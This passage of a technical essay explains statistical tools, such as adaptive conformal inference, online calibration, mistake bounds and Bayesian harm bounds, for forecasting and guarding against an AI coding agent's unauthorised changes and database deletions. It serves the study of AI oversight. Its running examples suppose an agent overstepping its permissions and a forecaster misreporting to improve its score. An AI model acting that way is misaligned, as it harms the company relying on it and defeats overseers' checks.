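$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-\alpha) = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta}$$

The threshold cannot go far outside the range from 0 to $B$. Once it reaches $B$, the set contains every outcome, so a miss is impossible and the threshold must fall. Below 0 the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the threshold must rise. If it starts between 0 and $B$, it can therefore never be more than $B+\eta$ from its starting point, and the total number of misses differs from $\alpha T$ by at most

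$$\frac{B+\eta}{\eta}$$

Here the number of misses can differ from the target by at most 1.05/0.05 = 21, however long the forecaster continues and whatever the data. Over 1,000 forecasts with a target of 100 misses, there must be between 79 and 121. Over a year of weekly forecasts, the guarantee allows up to 26 misses in 52, so it is useful only when forecasts are frequent. The method also requires knowing whether each outcome fell inside its set, which is a problem if the company reviews only some sessions (a later section covers this).

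A forecaster can meet the long-run coverage guarantee without knowing anything about the system. It could issue nine sets that contain every possible count, then one empty set, and repeat. Exactly one forecast in ten would miss, and the running total of misses would never be more than 0.9 from its target. An auditor who checked only long-run coverage would find no problem, so auditors also need to check how wide the sets are, and the coverage within shorter periods and separate kinds of work. Methods that calibrate probabilities on arbitrary data have a similar weakness.

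### What a tight long-run guarantee costs

ACI's threshold keeps moving even when the data are i.i.d. and it has already found the right value. Gui and colleagues ask how much accuracy a forecaster must give up in that stable case to have a guarantee that holds for all data. They require the number of misses to stay within a limit of

$$|\text{misses} - \alpha T| \le \kappa T^{1-\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how tight the limit is. ACI with a constant step has $\beta = 1$, because its limit does not grow with $T$. They measure the cost against an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution and whose sets have exactly the right coverage every time. The cost is the expected number of outcomes that one forecaster's set contains and the other's does not.

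Part of that error is unavoidable. A forecaster who learns the threshold from $t$ past observations gets the coverage wrong by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the sum of these errors over $T$ forecasts is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

The limit adds further loss only if $\beta$ is at least 1/2, because even the ideal forecaster's misses vary by chance. With a 10% miss rate and 10,000 forecasts, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30, so the ideal forecaster would be off target by more than a limit of 21 nearly half the time. To stay within the limit, a method has to widen its sets after an unlucky run and narrow them after a lucky one, even though the system hasn't changed. It takes roughly $L^2$ forecasts for chance to push the total $L$ misses off target, and the method then has to reverse about $L$ outcomes. This makes about $T/L$ reversals over $T$ forecasts, so if $L$ is proportional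 to $T^{1-\beta}$, the added loss is proportional to $T^\beta$.

The lowest possible cost is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is at most 1/2, and to $T^\beta$ when $\beta$ is larger. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is the same as with no limit at all. The table shows the rates for 10,000 forecasts, ignoring constant factors.

| $\beta$ | Permitted deviation, $T^{1-\beta}$ | Lowest possible cost | Cost of ACI with shrinking steps |
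|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

Ordinary conformal prediction can achieve the lowest rate with one added safeguard. The forecaster issues a set containing every outcome when another miss would break the limit, and an empty set when another success would break it. In simulations with $\beta = 0.3$, this safeguard was almost never needed. When it is used, its sets are as uninformative as those of the forecaster who alternates between full and empty sets.

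If the system is probably stable, the result supports using ACI with steps that shrink over time in proportion to $t^{-(1-\beta)}$, with $\beta$ below 1/2. The threshold then settles at the right value, but small steps make it slow to react to change. Suppose a model update after 10,000 forecasts requires the threshold to rise by 0.2. This takes five misses with a constant step of 0.05, and at least 56 with steps of $t^{-0.6}$. A company that expects updates could keep the step constant, or let it shrink and restart it whenever the company learns of a change. The theorem does not show which is better, because it compares step sizes only on i.i.d. data. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative during drift.

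### Recalculating old errors

Many adaptive methods also respond late because they update the forecasting model as data arrive but don't recompute past errors with the updated model. After a change, the width of the prediction set therefore still depends on the errors of a model that the forecaster no longer uses.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) presents a method that recalculates all the errors in the window at every step. For each past observation, it computes the leave-one-out error, which is the error the current model would have made if it had been fitted only to the others in the window. Normally this would mean refitting the model once per observation. For some kinds of regression, though, the leave-one-out error equals the ordinary error divided by $1-S_{ii}$, where $S_{ii}$ is the influence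 of observation $i$ on its own prediction. The computation per step then grows with the square of the window length instead of its fourth power.

In one simulated test of the method, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 observations. With a coverage target of 90% and ordinary ACI, the recalculated sets had 90.5% coverage and an average width of 2.89. The same regression without recalculation had 95.5% coverage and an average width of 4.13. The recalculated sets were 30% narrower, partly because the older method covered more than it needed to. In a second simulation they were 19% narrower. On data about crime, electricity prices and a share price, coverage also stayed steadier than with the older methods.

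None of these tests involved an AI system's behaviour, and the shortcut works only for certain regression models. Jun and Ohn used windows of 250 observations throughout and found that longer windows tended to make the sets too wide, while shorter ones could miss the target coverage. Collecting 250 weekly counts would take the company almost five years, so the method suits quantities that the company can measure in every session.

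## Calibration without assumptions about the data

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees long-run coverage however the data change. Forecasters can get a similar guarantee for probabilities, and the usual proof assumes the worst possible data. In each of $T$ rounds, the forecaster states a probability $p_t$ for an event, and an opponent who knows all earlier forecasts and outcomes decides whether the event occurs ($y_t = 1$) or not ($y_t = 0$). The opponent is hypothetical, but a method that stays calibrated against it also stays calibrated through silent updates and changes in usage, because the opponent could have chosen the same outcomes.

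### Why the forecaster has to randomise

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and make the event occur exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2. Errors in rounds with the same forecast have the same direction, so they cannot cancel, and the total error over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$.

Philip Dawid published this example in 1985. He had shown earlier that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated, and had wondered whether any such forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. In his proof, the event's actual probability differs from the forecast, such as 52% after a forecast of 2%.

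Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed in 1998 that the opponent's advantage disappears if the forecaster may randomise. The opponent still knows the forecaster's method, but has to choose the outcome before seeing which forecast the forecaster draws. (Forecasts that people read and react to break this condition, as a later section explains.)

Randomising helps the forecaster limit the errors an opponent can force. A forecast's surplus is the number of events that followed it minus the number it implied. Suppose "40%" has a surplus of 3 and "50%" has a surplus of −1, so their squares sum to 10. If the forecaster is certain to say 40%, the opponent makes the event occur and the sum of squares rises to 14.0. If the forecaster is certain to say 50%, the opponent prevents the event and the sum rises to 11.3. But if the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability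 3/4, the expected sum is about 10.4 whatever the opponent does. The forecaster can bring the average error down to about the spacing between forecasts by repeating this with whichever two neighbouring forecasts have surpluses of opposite sign.

Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that its result could not be true, and that the paper was published seven years after its first version.

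### How many rounds calibration takes

Hart's proof also shows how quickly the error falls. He first reverses the order of play, so that the opponent must announce a strategy in advance. The forecaster then knows the probability of the event in each round and chooses the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced forecasts.

Rounding causes an error of at most $1/(2N)$ per round, and chance causes the rest. If the forecaster uses some forecast $k$ times, the number of events typically differs from its expected value by at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{k}$, because a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4. These differences add up to the most when the forecaster uses all $N$ forecasts equally often, $T/N$ times each:

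$$N \times \tfrac12\sqrt{T/N} = \tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$$

Dividing by $T$ and adding the rounding error gives an average error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}$$

When $T = N^3$, both terms equal $1/(2N)$, so the average error is at most $1/N$. The expected error is therefore at most 10 percentage points after a thousand rounds and one point after a million. The total error over all rounds is at most $T/N = T^{2/3}$.

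In reality the forecaster does not know the opponent's strategy. Hart handles this with John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games with finitely many strategies. If the forecaster has a good reply to each randomised strategy of the opponent, the theorem implies that one randomised strategy does equally well against all of them. The theorem does not identify that strategy, so forecasters need explicit methods such as the one above.

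### Binned and smooth calibration error

The error in Hart's proof is the binned or $\ell_1$ calibration error, which adds up the sizes of the surpluses:

$$\sum_p \Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-p)\Big|$$

Each distinct forecast has its own bin, which makes this measure very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give an example in which the event occurs in exactly half of the rounds. If the forecaster always says 50%, the binned error is zero. If the forecaster instead adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every round has its own bin, so errors from different rounds no longer cancel, and the binned error over 10,000 rounds rises to about 5,000. Wider bins have the same problem at their edges, where a tiny change can still put a forecast in a different bin.

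Smooth calibration error avoids the jump by treating nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same:

$$\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$$

The function $f$ gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may not differ by more than the forecasts do. The measure uses the weights that give the largest miscalibration. If each of the tiny amounts in the example is at most one millionth, the smooth error over 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.015.

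Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that smooth error is always within a constant factor of a slightly more lenient version of this distance.

The table gives the known limits on the total error, with examples for a million rounds that ignore constant factors.

| Measure | Best known guarantee | What no method can beat | For a million rounds |
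|---|---|---|---|
| Binned error | $T^{0.66294}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ | 9,500 and 1,800 |
| Smooth error | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Calibration distance | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |

For more than two decades, the best known exponent for binned error was 2/3. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, lowered it by an unspecified amount and also proved the lower bound of 0.54389. Their forecaster sometimes departs from the nearest grid point so that errors cancel. For example, a forecaster who said 40% when the true probability was 41% can cancel that error by saying 40% when the true probability is 39%. The opponent tries to order the probabilities so that the forecaster has few chances to cancel errors.

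*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) turned an earlier proof into an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, although doubling the number of rounds makes it take about eleven times as long. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.66294. The practical gain so far is small, because for a million rounds $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, only about 5% more than $T^{0.66294}$.

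### Ji and Gu's opponent

*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) shows that smooth error can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ when forecasting $T$ fair coin tosses, even though the number of heads varies by about $\sqrt{T}$. When there have been more heads than forecast, the forecaster gives heads a probability slightly above 50% until the total of its forecasts catches up. These small adjustments add little to smooth error.

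Ji and Gu's opponent makes the adjustments expensive. Let $S$ be the surplus over all rounds so far, and let $r = \sqrt{T}/3$. The opponent makes the event occur with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{S}{4r}$$

With 10,000 rounds, $r$ is about 33, so a surplus of 20 raises the probability to 65% and a surplus of −20 lowers it to 35%. To move the surplus back toward zero, the forecaster must forecast more than 65% in the first case and less than 35% in the second. The high forecasts are then too high and the low ones too low, which a weight of $f(p) = \tfrac12 - p$ detects.

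If the forecaster does not adjust, the surplus wanders until it reaches $r$ or $-r$. From then on the opponent makes the event occur every time if the surplus is positive and never if it is negative, so the surplus cannot shrink. Either way the expected smooth error is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$. Ji and Gu prove the same limit for an opponent who knows the forecaster's method but must fix all the outcomes before the first round.

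### A deterministic forecaster

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, describe a method that reaches the $\sqrt{T}$ rate without randomising. The forecaster uses the forecasts $0, 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$ and keeps a running surplus for each:

1. The forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a surplus of at least zero and the higher with a surplus of at most zero. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can never have a negative surplus and a forecast of 1 can never have a positive one.
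2. The forecaster issues either of the two.
3. If the event occurs, the forecaster records the round under the higher forecast, and otherwise under the lower one, whichever of them was issued.

The lower forecast gains a round only when the event fails to occur, which reduces its surplus. The higher one gains a round only when the event occurs, which raises its surplus from zero or below. No surplus ever exceeds 1 in size, so the recorded forecasts have a binned error of at most $m+1$. The issued forecasts differ from the recorded ones by at most $1/m$ per round, so their calibration distance is at most

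$$m + 1 + \frac{T}{m}$$

which equals $2\sqrt{T}+1$ when $m = \sqrt{T}$.

This does not contradict Dawid's example. Suppose the forecaster uses whole percentages, always takes the lowest suitable pair and issues the lower of the two. Against Dawid's opponent, the forecasts soon alternate between 49% and 50%, and the event happens after every 49% and never after 50%. The binned error is very large, but moving all these forecasts to 49.5% would almost make them calibrated. Someone who acts only on forecasts of at least 50% would still act in exactly the rounds where the event does not happen. A small calibration distance is useful to people whose response changes gradually with the forecast, but it does not protect those who use a sharp cut-off, such as the company's rule of reviewing sessions above 5%.

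### Why the guarantee is weak for rare events

The company's agent handles 10,000 sessions a month, so $2\sqrt{T}+1$ is 201. That is an average error of about 2 percentage points per session, as large as the rate of unauthorised changes. In a month with 200 unauthorised changes, a forecaster who predicts 0% for every session would have a calibration distance of 200 and so would meet the guarantee.

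Reducing the average error to 0.1 points requires about four million rounds, which would take the company 33 years. If sessions were independent, about 20,000 of them would give a standard error of 0.1 points. For an event that happens once in 100,000 sessions, reducing the average error to the event's own rate would take 40 billion rounds.

The bound is this loose because it has to cover an opponent who can make the event common at any moment. Better methods might tighten it, since Ji and Gu's lower bound rules out only guarantees of an average distance below about 0.03 points after 10,000 rounds. But a forecaster who knows that the event will stay rare can use that assumption about the data to get more from the earlier methods.

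### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

A forecaster who always predicts the correct overall rate is calibrated, even though the forecasts don't distinguish safe sessions from risky ones. One remedy is to require calibration within groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls this multicalibration and measures it by the largest binned error in any group, using only that group's rounds.

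With a few fixed groups, the company can run a separate copy of the deterministic forecaster for each. In one month, the average error is at most 2.2 points for the 8,000 bug fixes and 4.5 points for the 2,000 sessions of server and database work. A constant forecast of 2% for server work whose true rate is 6% is off by 4 points, which is still within the one-month limit. After two months the limit for server work falls to 3.2 points, and the constant forecast exceeds it.

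If groups overlap, the company needs one copy for every combination. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, which average fewer than ten sessions each per month. Other algorithms handle many overlapping groups at once. Their binned error is about $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|G|}$ for $|G|$ groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of only 1.7.

The exponent cannot fall below 2/3 if groups may depend on the forecast. The proof uses only three groups: rounds in which the forecast is well above the true probability, well below it, or about right. Dagan and colleagues' forecaster gains by letting overestimates and underestimates cancel, but these groups separate them.

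Another remedy is to judge forecasts by the Brier score or another proper score, which rewards honest probabilities. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that if miscalibration disappears under the Brier score, it also disappears under every other bounded proper score. A company that acts on such forecasts could therefore not have gained, on average, by switching to another action whenever it saw a particular forecast. However, a constant forecast, even if calibrated, doesn't help the company choose which sessions to review.

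To keep useful distinctions, the company can start from forecasts that already contain them. If a risk model labels sessions "low", "medium" or "high", the company can use the past frequency of unauthorised changes under each label as its forecast. Foster and Hart show that, for every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, this method eventually scores at least as well as the risk model would with its miscalibration corrected in hindsight. Their results do not cover the logarithmic score, which suits rare events better than the Brier score but is unbounded.

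### When honesty scores worse

If an auditor rewards a small calibration error, the forecaster may do better by lying. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three blocks of rounds. Suppose each block has 100 rounds. In the first block, a fair coin toss decides whether the event occurs in each round. The event never occurs in the second block and always occurs in the third. The forecaster knows all this, so the honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%.

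If the coin gives 55 events, the honest forecaster has a binned error of 5. A dishonest forecaster can reduce the error to zero by also saying 50% in the first ten rounds of the second block, because the event then follows 55 out of 110 forecasts of 50%. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that forecasters can also score better by understating their certainty under a measure meant for forecasts that guide decisions.

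Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that all the existing measures they examined can reward dishonest forecasts, and proposed one under which honesty is optimal up to a constant factor. Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can completely remove the incentive to misreport. Occasionally, honest forecasts will look badly miscalibrated by chance, and the forecaster can then improve the record with a dishonest forecast.

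But they can make the incentive to forecast dishonestly tiny. Their measure subtracts an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error, sets any negative result to zero, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. As the number of rounds grows, the honest forecaster's expected error approaches the lowest any strategy could achieve.

An auditor can avoid most of the problem by basing rewards on the Brier score and using calibration only to diagnose errors. In the example, the honest forecaster's squared errors total 25 and the dishonest one's total 27.5.

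### Averages and disasters

The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose the event is the deletion of a production database, and the version of the deterministic forecaster that faced Dawid's opponent has already forecast thousands of sessions without a deletion. Then an unannounced update makes the agent delete a database in every session. The forecast rises by one percentage point per deletion, so it takes 50 deletions to reach 50%, and the forecaster stays well within the limit of 201 throughout.

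Like adaptive conformal inference, the method needs the outcome of every round. If the company stops updating the forecaster after a test period, the guarantee does not cover later forecasts. A good record in testing does not extend it, because the errors that the bound allows may all come after deployment. Testers cannot trigger all of these errors beforehand, since they would have to find every input on which the forecaster fails.

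An average guarantee can still be enough for repeated work in which a single error does little harm. Suppose a developer uses an AI system to search a new model for dangerous behaviour before release. If the search fails in 10% of attempts, the developer can repeat it, and those failures do not mean that the new model misbehaves 10% of the time. Even if the bound permits 1,000 failures in a row, a developer who makes many more attempts than that will get useful results. This works only if someone keeps supplying correct feedback, and people may not keep up with a system that works much faster than they do.

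### Mistake bounds

With a stronger assumption, a forecaster can limit the number of errors instead of their average size. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting whether the agent will overstep, and one of them is always right. The forecaster follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the forecaster makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence and whoever chooses it. This limit, called a mistake bound, requires a strict form of realisability, in which the list must contain a perfect rule. No such rule exists for a system that behaves randomly. The bound also does not restrict when the mistakes happen, so all nine could come after deployment.

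The lowest bound on mistakes that any method can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this to language models by treating a model's possible safe responses as the set of rules and counting the mistakes the model makes relative to the safest response. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension within a constant factor in polynomial time. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people without access to the safe responses cannot predict how many mistakes the model will make, and that this hinders attackers as well as honest users.

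The conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. The theorem is about the hardest sets of rules, and nobody has shown that the safe responses of a real model form such a set. For any finite set, the halving argument gives an easy upper limit on the dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. The paper's experiments consist of a few prompts to models such as GPT-4o. Even if the exact dimension cannot be computed, a company can estimate how often a model misbehaves by sampling its answers, which does not require a mistake bound.

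## Bayesian forecasts when one of the hypotheses is true

The mistake bound relied on rules that make yes-or-no predictions. A Bayesian forecaster instead uses hypotheses that give probabilities, which suits a system that behaves randomly. One hypothesis must still be true, meaning it gives the right probabilities, but the forecaster does not need to know which one.

### Hypotheses about whole sequences

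Bayesian updating does not require independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, because each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. One hypothesis might be that the agent oversteps in 2% of sessions, independently of what came before. Another might be that the rate doubles after the supplier's next update, and a third that one unauthorised change makes another more likely in the same repository. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) develops the theory without assuming i.i.d. data.

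The forecaster gives each hypothesis $i$ a prior probability $w_i$ and averages the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the first $n$ outcomes, $x_{1:n}$:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(x_{1:n})$$

The forecast for the next outcome is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, each weighted by that hypothesis's posterior probability (its probability given the data so far).

Suppose the company's prior is 99.9% that the rate stays at 2% and 0.1% that it doubles to 4% at the next update. If the rate does double, the two hypotheses become about equally probable after 870 sessions, or less than three days of the company's traffic.

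The log-loss bound follows from the sum. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true hypothesis's term. If that hypothesis has prior $w$ and gives the data probability $P^*(x_{1:n})$, then $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w\,P^*(x_{1:n})$. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\ln P^*(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is the forecaster's total log loss over $n$ outcomes. It exceeds the loss of somebody who knew the true hypothesis from the start by at most $\ln(1/w)$. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, the excess is at most about 6.9 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms), however large $n$ is.

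If the right probability is 2%, forecasting 3% adds 0.0019 nats per session to the log loss on average. The expected number of sessions with that error is therefore at most about 3,600, however long the agent runs. As with the mistake bound, those sessions could all come late, such as after next year's update.

Hutter also bounds the cost of acting on the forecasts. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, and somebody who knows the truth expects to pay $L$ in total, the forecaster expects to pay at most

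$$\Big(\sqrt{L}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}\Big)^2$$

If the company knows the rates for the two kinds of work, its reviews and uncaught changes cost $36,000 a month, or 180 in units of $200. If it instead relies on a forecaster with a prior of 0.001 on the truth, they would cost at most about $59,000 in the first month, and at most 17% more over a year than with known rates. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* also assumes that the decisions do not influence the outcomes.

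If the hypotheses are all the possible constant rates, weighted equally, no single rate has a prior above zero, and the bound on excess loss grows slowly with the data. After $k$ unauthorised changes in $n$ sessions, the probability that the next session will contain one is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, a rule proposed by Laplace. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, prove that this rule gives any sequence of $n$ sessions at least $1/(n+1)$ times the probability that the best constant rate gives it. The excess loss is therefore at most $\ln(n+1)$, which is 9.2 nats after 10,000 sessions and 13.8 after a million.

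### Dawid's theorem

A coherent forecaster derives every forecast, by the rules of probability, from one joint distribution over everything that might happen. Suppose the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and an auditor selects sessions for a test, choosing each one before anybody knows its outcome. Dawid (1982) proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that the forecaster must give probability one to the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of the event in the selected sessions shrinking to zero as the number of those sessions grows without limit. An auditor who selects the sessions with forecasts close to 2% is testing ordinary calibration, which requires the event to occur in about 2% of them.

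The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error $y_i - p_i$ has an expected value of zero given the past. The running total of errors is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so after $k$ selected sessions the total is typically no larger than $\tfrac12\sqrt{k}$. The average error is then typically no larger than $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

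The theorem concerns the forecaster's belief that it will be calibrated. That belief is correct under realisability, meaning that the true hypothesis has a positive prior. The forecaster's probability of miscalibration is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. If that average is zero, every hypothesis with a positive prior gives miscalibration a probability of zero, including the true one.

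An auditor can expose a wrong set of hypotheses by choosing which sessions to test. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, misalignment was more likely when the previous session in the same repository contained misalignment. Forecasts from Laplace's rule would settle near the overall frequency and look calibrated across all sessions, but an auditor who tested only the sessions that follow a misaligned one would find them too low.

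Dawid found his own theorem troubling because forecasters in practice are seldom well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster picks a number each week and gives a 50% chance that the count of unauthorised changes will exceed it, but for years the count exceeds it 80% of the time. Coherence requires the forecaster to keep saying 50% rather than correct it to 80%, because the forecaster has supposedly taken the whole record into account already. The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which Dawid calls compelling and which forbids giving probability zero to something that could really happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical model, and replace them when they fail, even though coherence forbids it.

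In a published reply, Joseph Kadane saw no paradox, because coherence requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also argued that nobody can state in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery. On either view, the company should check its Bayesian forecaster against outcomes, because the forecaster's confidence in its calibration is not evidence that it is calibrated.

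### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two forecasters, here called Ann and Bob, who see the same data. The theorem assumes that Ann gives a positive probability to every event that Bob does, a condition called absolute continuity. Bob must then be certain that Ann's probabilities for the whole future will converge to his. If Bob's probabilities are the true ones, Ann will learn to forecast correctly. Ann meets the condition if she gives the truth a positive prior probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for this convergence.

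*Merging of Opinions*, from the economics teaching site QuantEcon, gives an example of two forecasters who watch tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Their initial probabilities of heads are 11% and 89%. After 600 tosses, of which 64.3% are heads, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 63.5% and 64.7%. Their probabilities for some events further in the future still differ by as much as 23 percentage points, down from 99.

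The theorem does not cover this coin, because both forecasters spread their priors smoothly over all possible rates and so give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. Their opinions still merge, by a different theorem about smooth priors. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, under a Bayesian reading, the Blackwell–Dubins result concerns only what a forecaster believes will happen. Agreement between two teams is weak evidence that either is right, since teams that start with the same mistaken hypotheses agree from the beginning.

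### A bound on the probability of harm

A good average record is not enough when a forecaster must decide whether to block an action. If the true hypothesis gives a high probability of harm but has a low posterior, the posterior-weighted average over hypotheses will be too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

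For i.i.d. data, the posterior on the true hypothesis converges to one if its prior is above zero. The forecaster can multiply each hypothesis's posterior by the harm probability it gives, and pick the hypothesis with the largest product. After some finite number of observations, which the theorem does not give, the chosen hypothesis never gives a lower probability of harm than the true one.

For other data the posterior need not converge. Suppose two hypotheses disagree only about the first session. If that session's outcome favours the false one, later sessions cannot correct the error. Hypotheses that differ only in untested contexts raise the same problem, which a later section covers. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

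The proof follows $W$, which is 1 divided by the posterior on the truth. Let $w$ now be the current posterior on the truth, $P^*(z)$ the true probability of the next outcome $z$, and $\xi(z)$ the forecaster's average probability for it. Bayes' rule changes the posterior to $wP^*(z)/\xi(z)$, so the expected next value of $W$ is

$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{\xi(z)}{w\,P^*(z)} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_z \xi(z) \le \frac{1}{w}$$

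The sum covers the outcomes that are possible under the truth, and their $\xi(z)$ values add up to at most 1. $W$ is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value.

For example, suppose the true rate is 2%, the only other hypothesis is 6%, and each has a posterior of 0.5, so $W = 2$. If the agent oversteps, the posterior of the true rate falls to 0.25 and $W$ rises to 4. If it does not, the posterior rises to 0.510 and $W$ falls to 1.96. The expected value of $W$ is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 1.96, which is still 2.

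Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that such a process ever grows by a given factor. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy now, sell at that point and expect a profit, which is impossible. So $W$ has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, which happens when the posterior on the truth falls to a twentieth of its prior. With a prior of 0.001 and $\delta = 0.05$, the posterior stays at or above 0.00005 forever with probability at least 95%.

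The forecaster can therefore ignore very improbable hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior on the truth (a product of 0.00005 here), then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this credible set contains the truth at all times. When it does, the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the set gives is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

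Suppose the company wants to know the probability that a certain command will delete a database, and it has three hypotheses:

| Posterior | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.0999 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 30% |

The average is 0.19%. With $\alpha$ just below 0.00005, all three hypotheses are in the credible set and the bound is 30%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the set excludes the most pessimistic hypothesis and the bound falls to 1%, but the guarantee no longer holds for a prior of 0.001.

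Choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and so knowing roughly which hypothesis is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, gives no general guidance on how to choose $\alpha$.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The 1,024 possible lists have equal priors, so a 95% guarantee again requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent tends to choose arms it expects to give high rewards, so the data are not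 i.i.d.

Four guardrails each blocked any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. Each condition ran for 10,000 games of up to 25 choices.

| Guardrail | Harm probability it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known truth | The true one | Almost no explosions at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Posterior average | The average over all hypotheses | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits |
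| Credible set | The highest in the set | Low $\alpha$: almost every arm blocked, few explosions, little reward. High $\alpha$: frequent explosions |
| I.i.d. rule | That of the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the credible set with low $\alpha$ |

Even the guardrail that used the true hypothesis failed when the risk limit was 10%, because small risks add up over repeated choices. Twenty-five choices with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

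In a separate run without blocking, the researchers checked how often the credible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With high $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low, so the good overall result came from the safer arms. A company testing such a guardrail should therefore check its estimates for dangerous actions separately. The conditions were also ideal for the method, since the true list was always among the hypotheses and the computer could evaluate all 1,024 of them.

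### Harm and recorded harm

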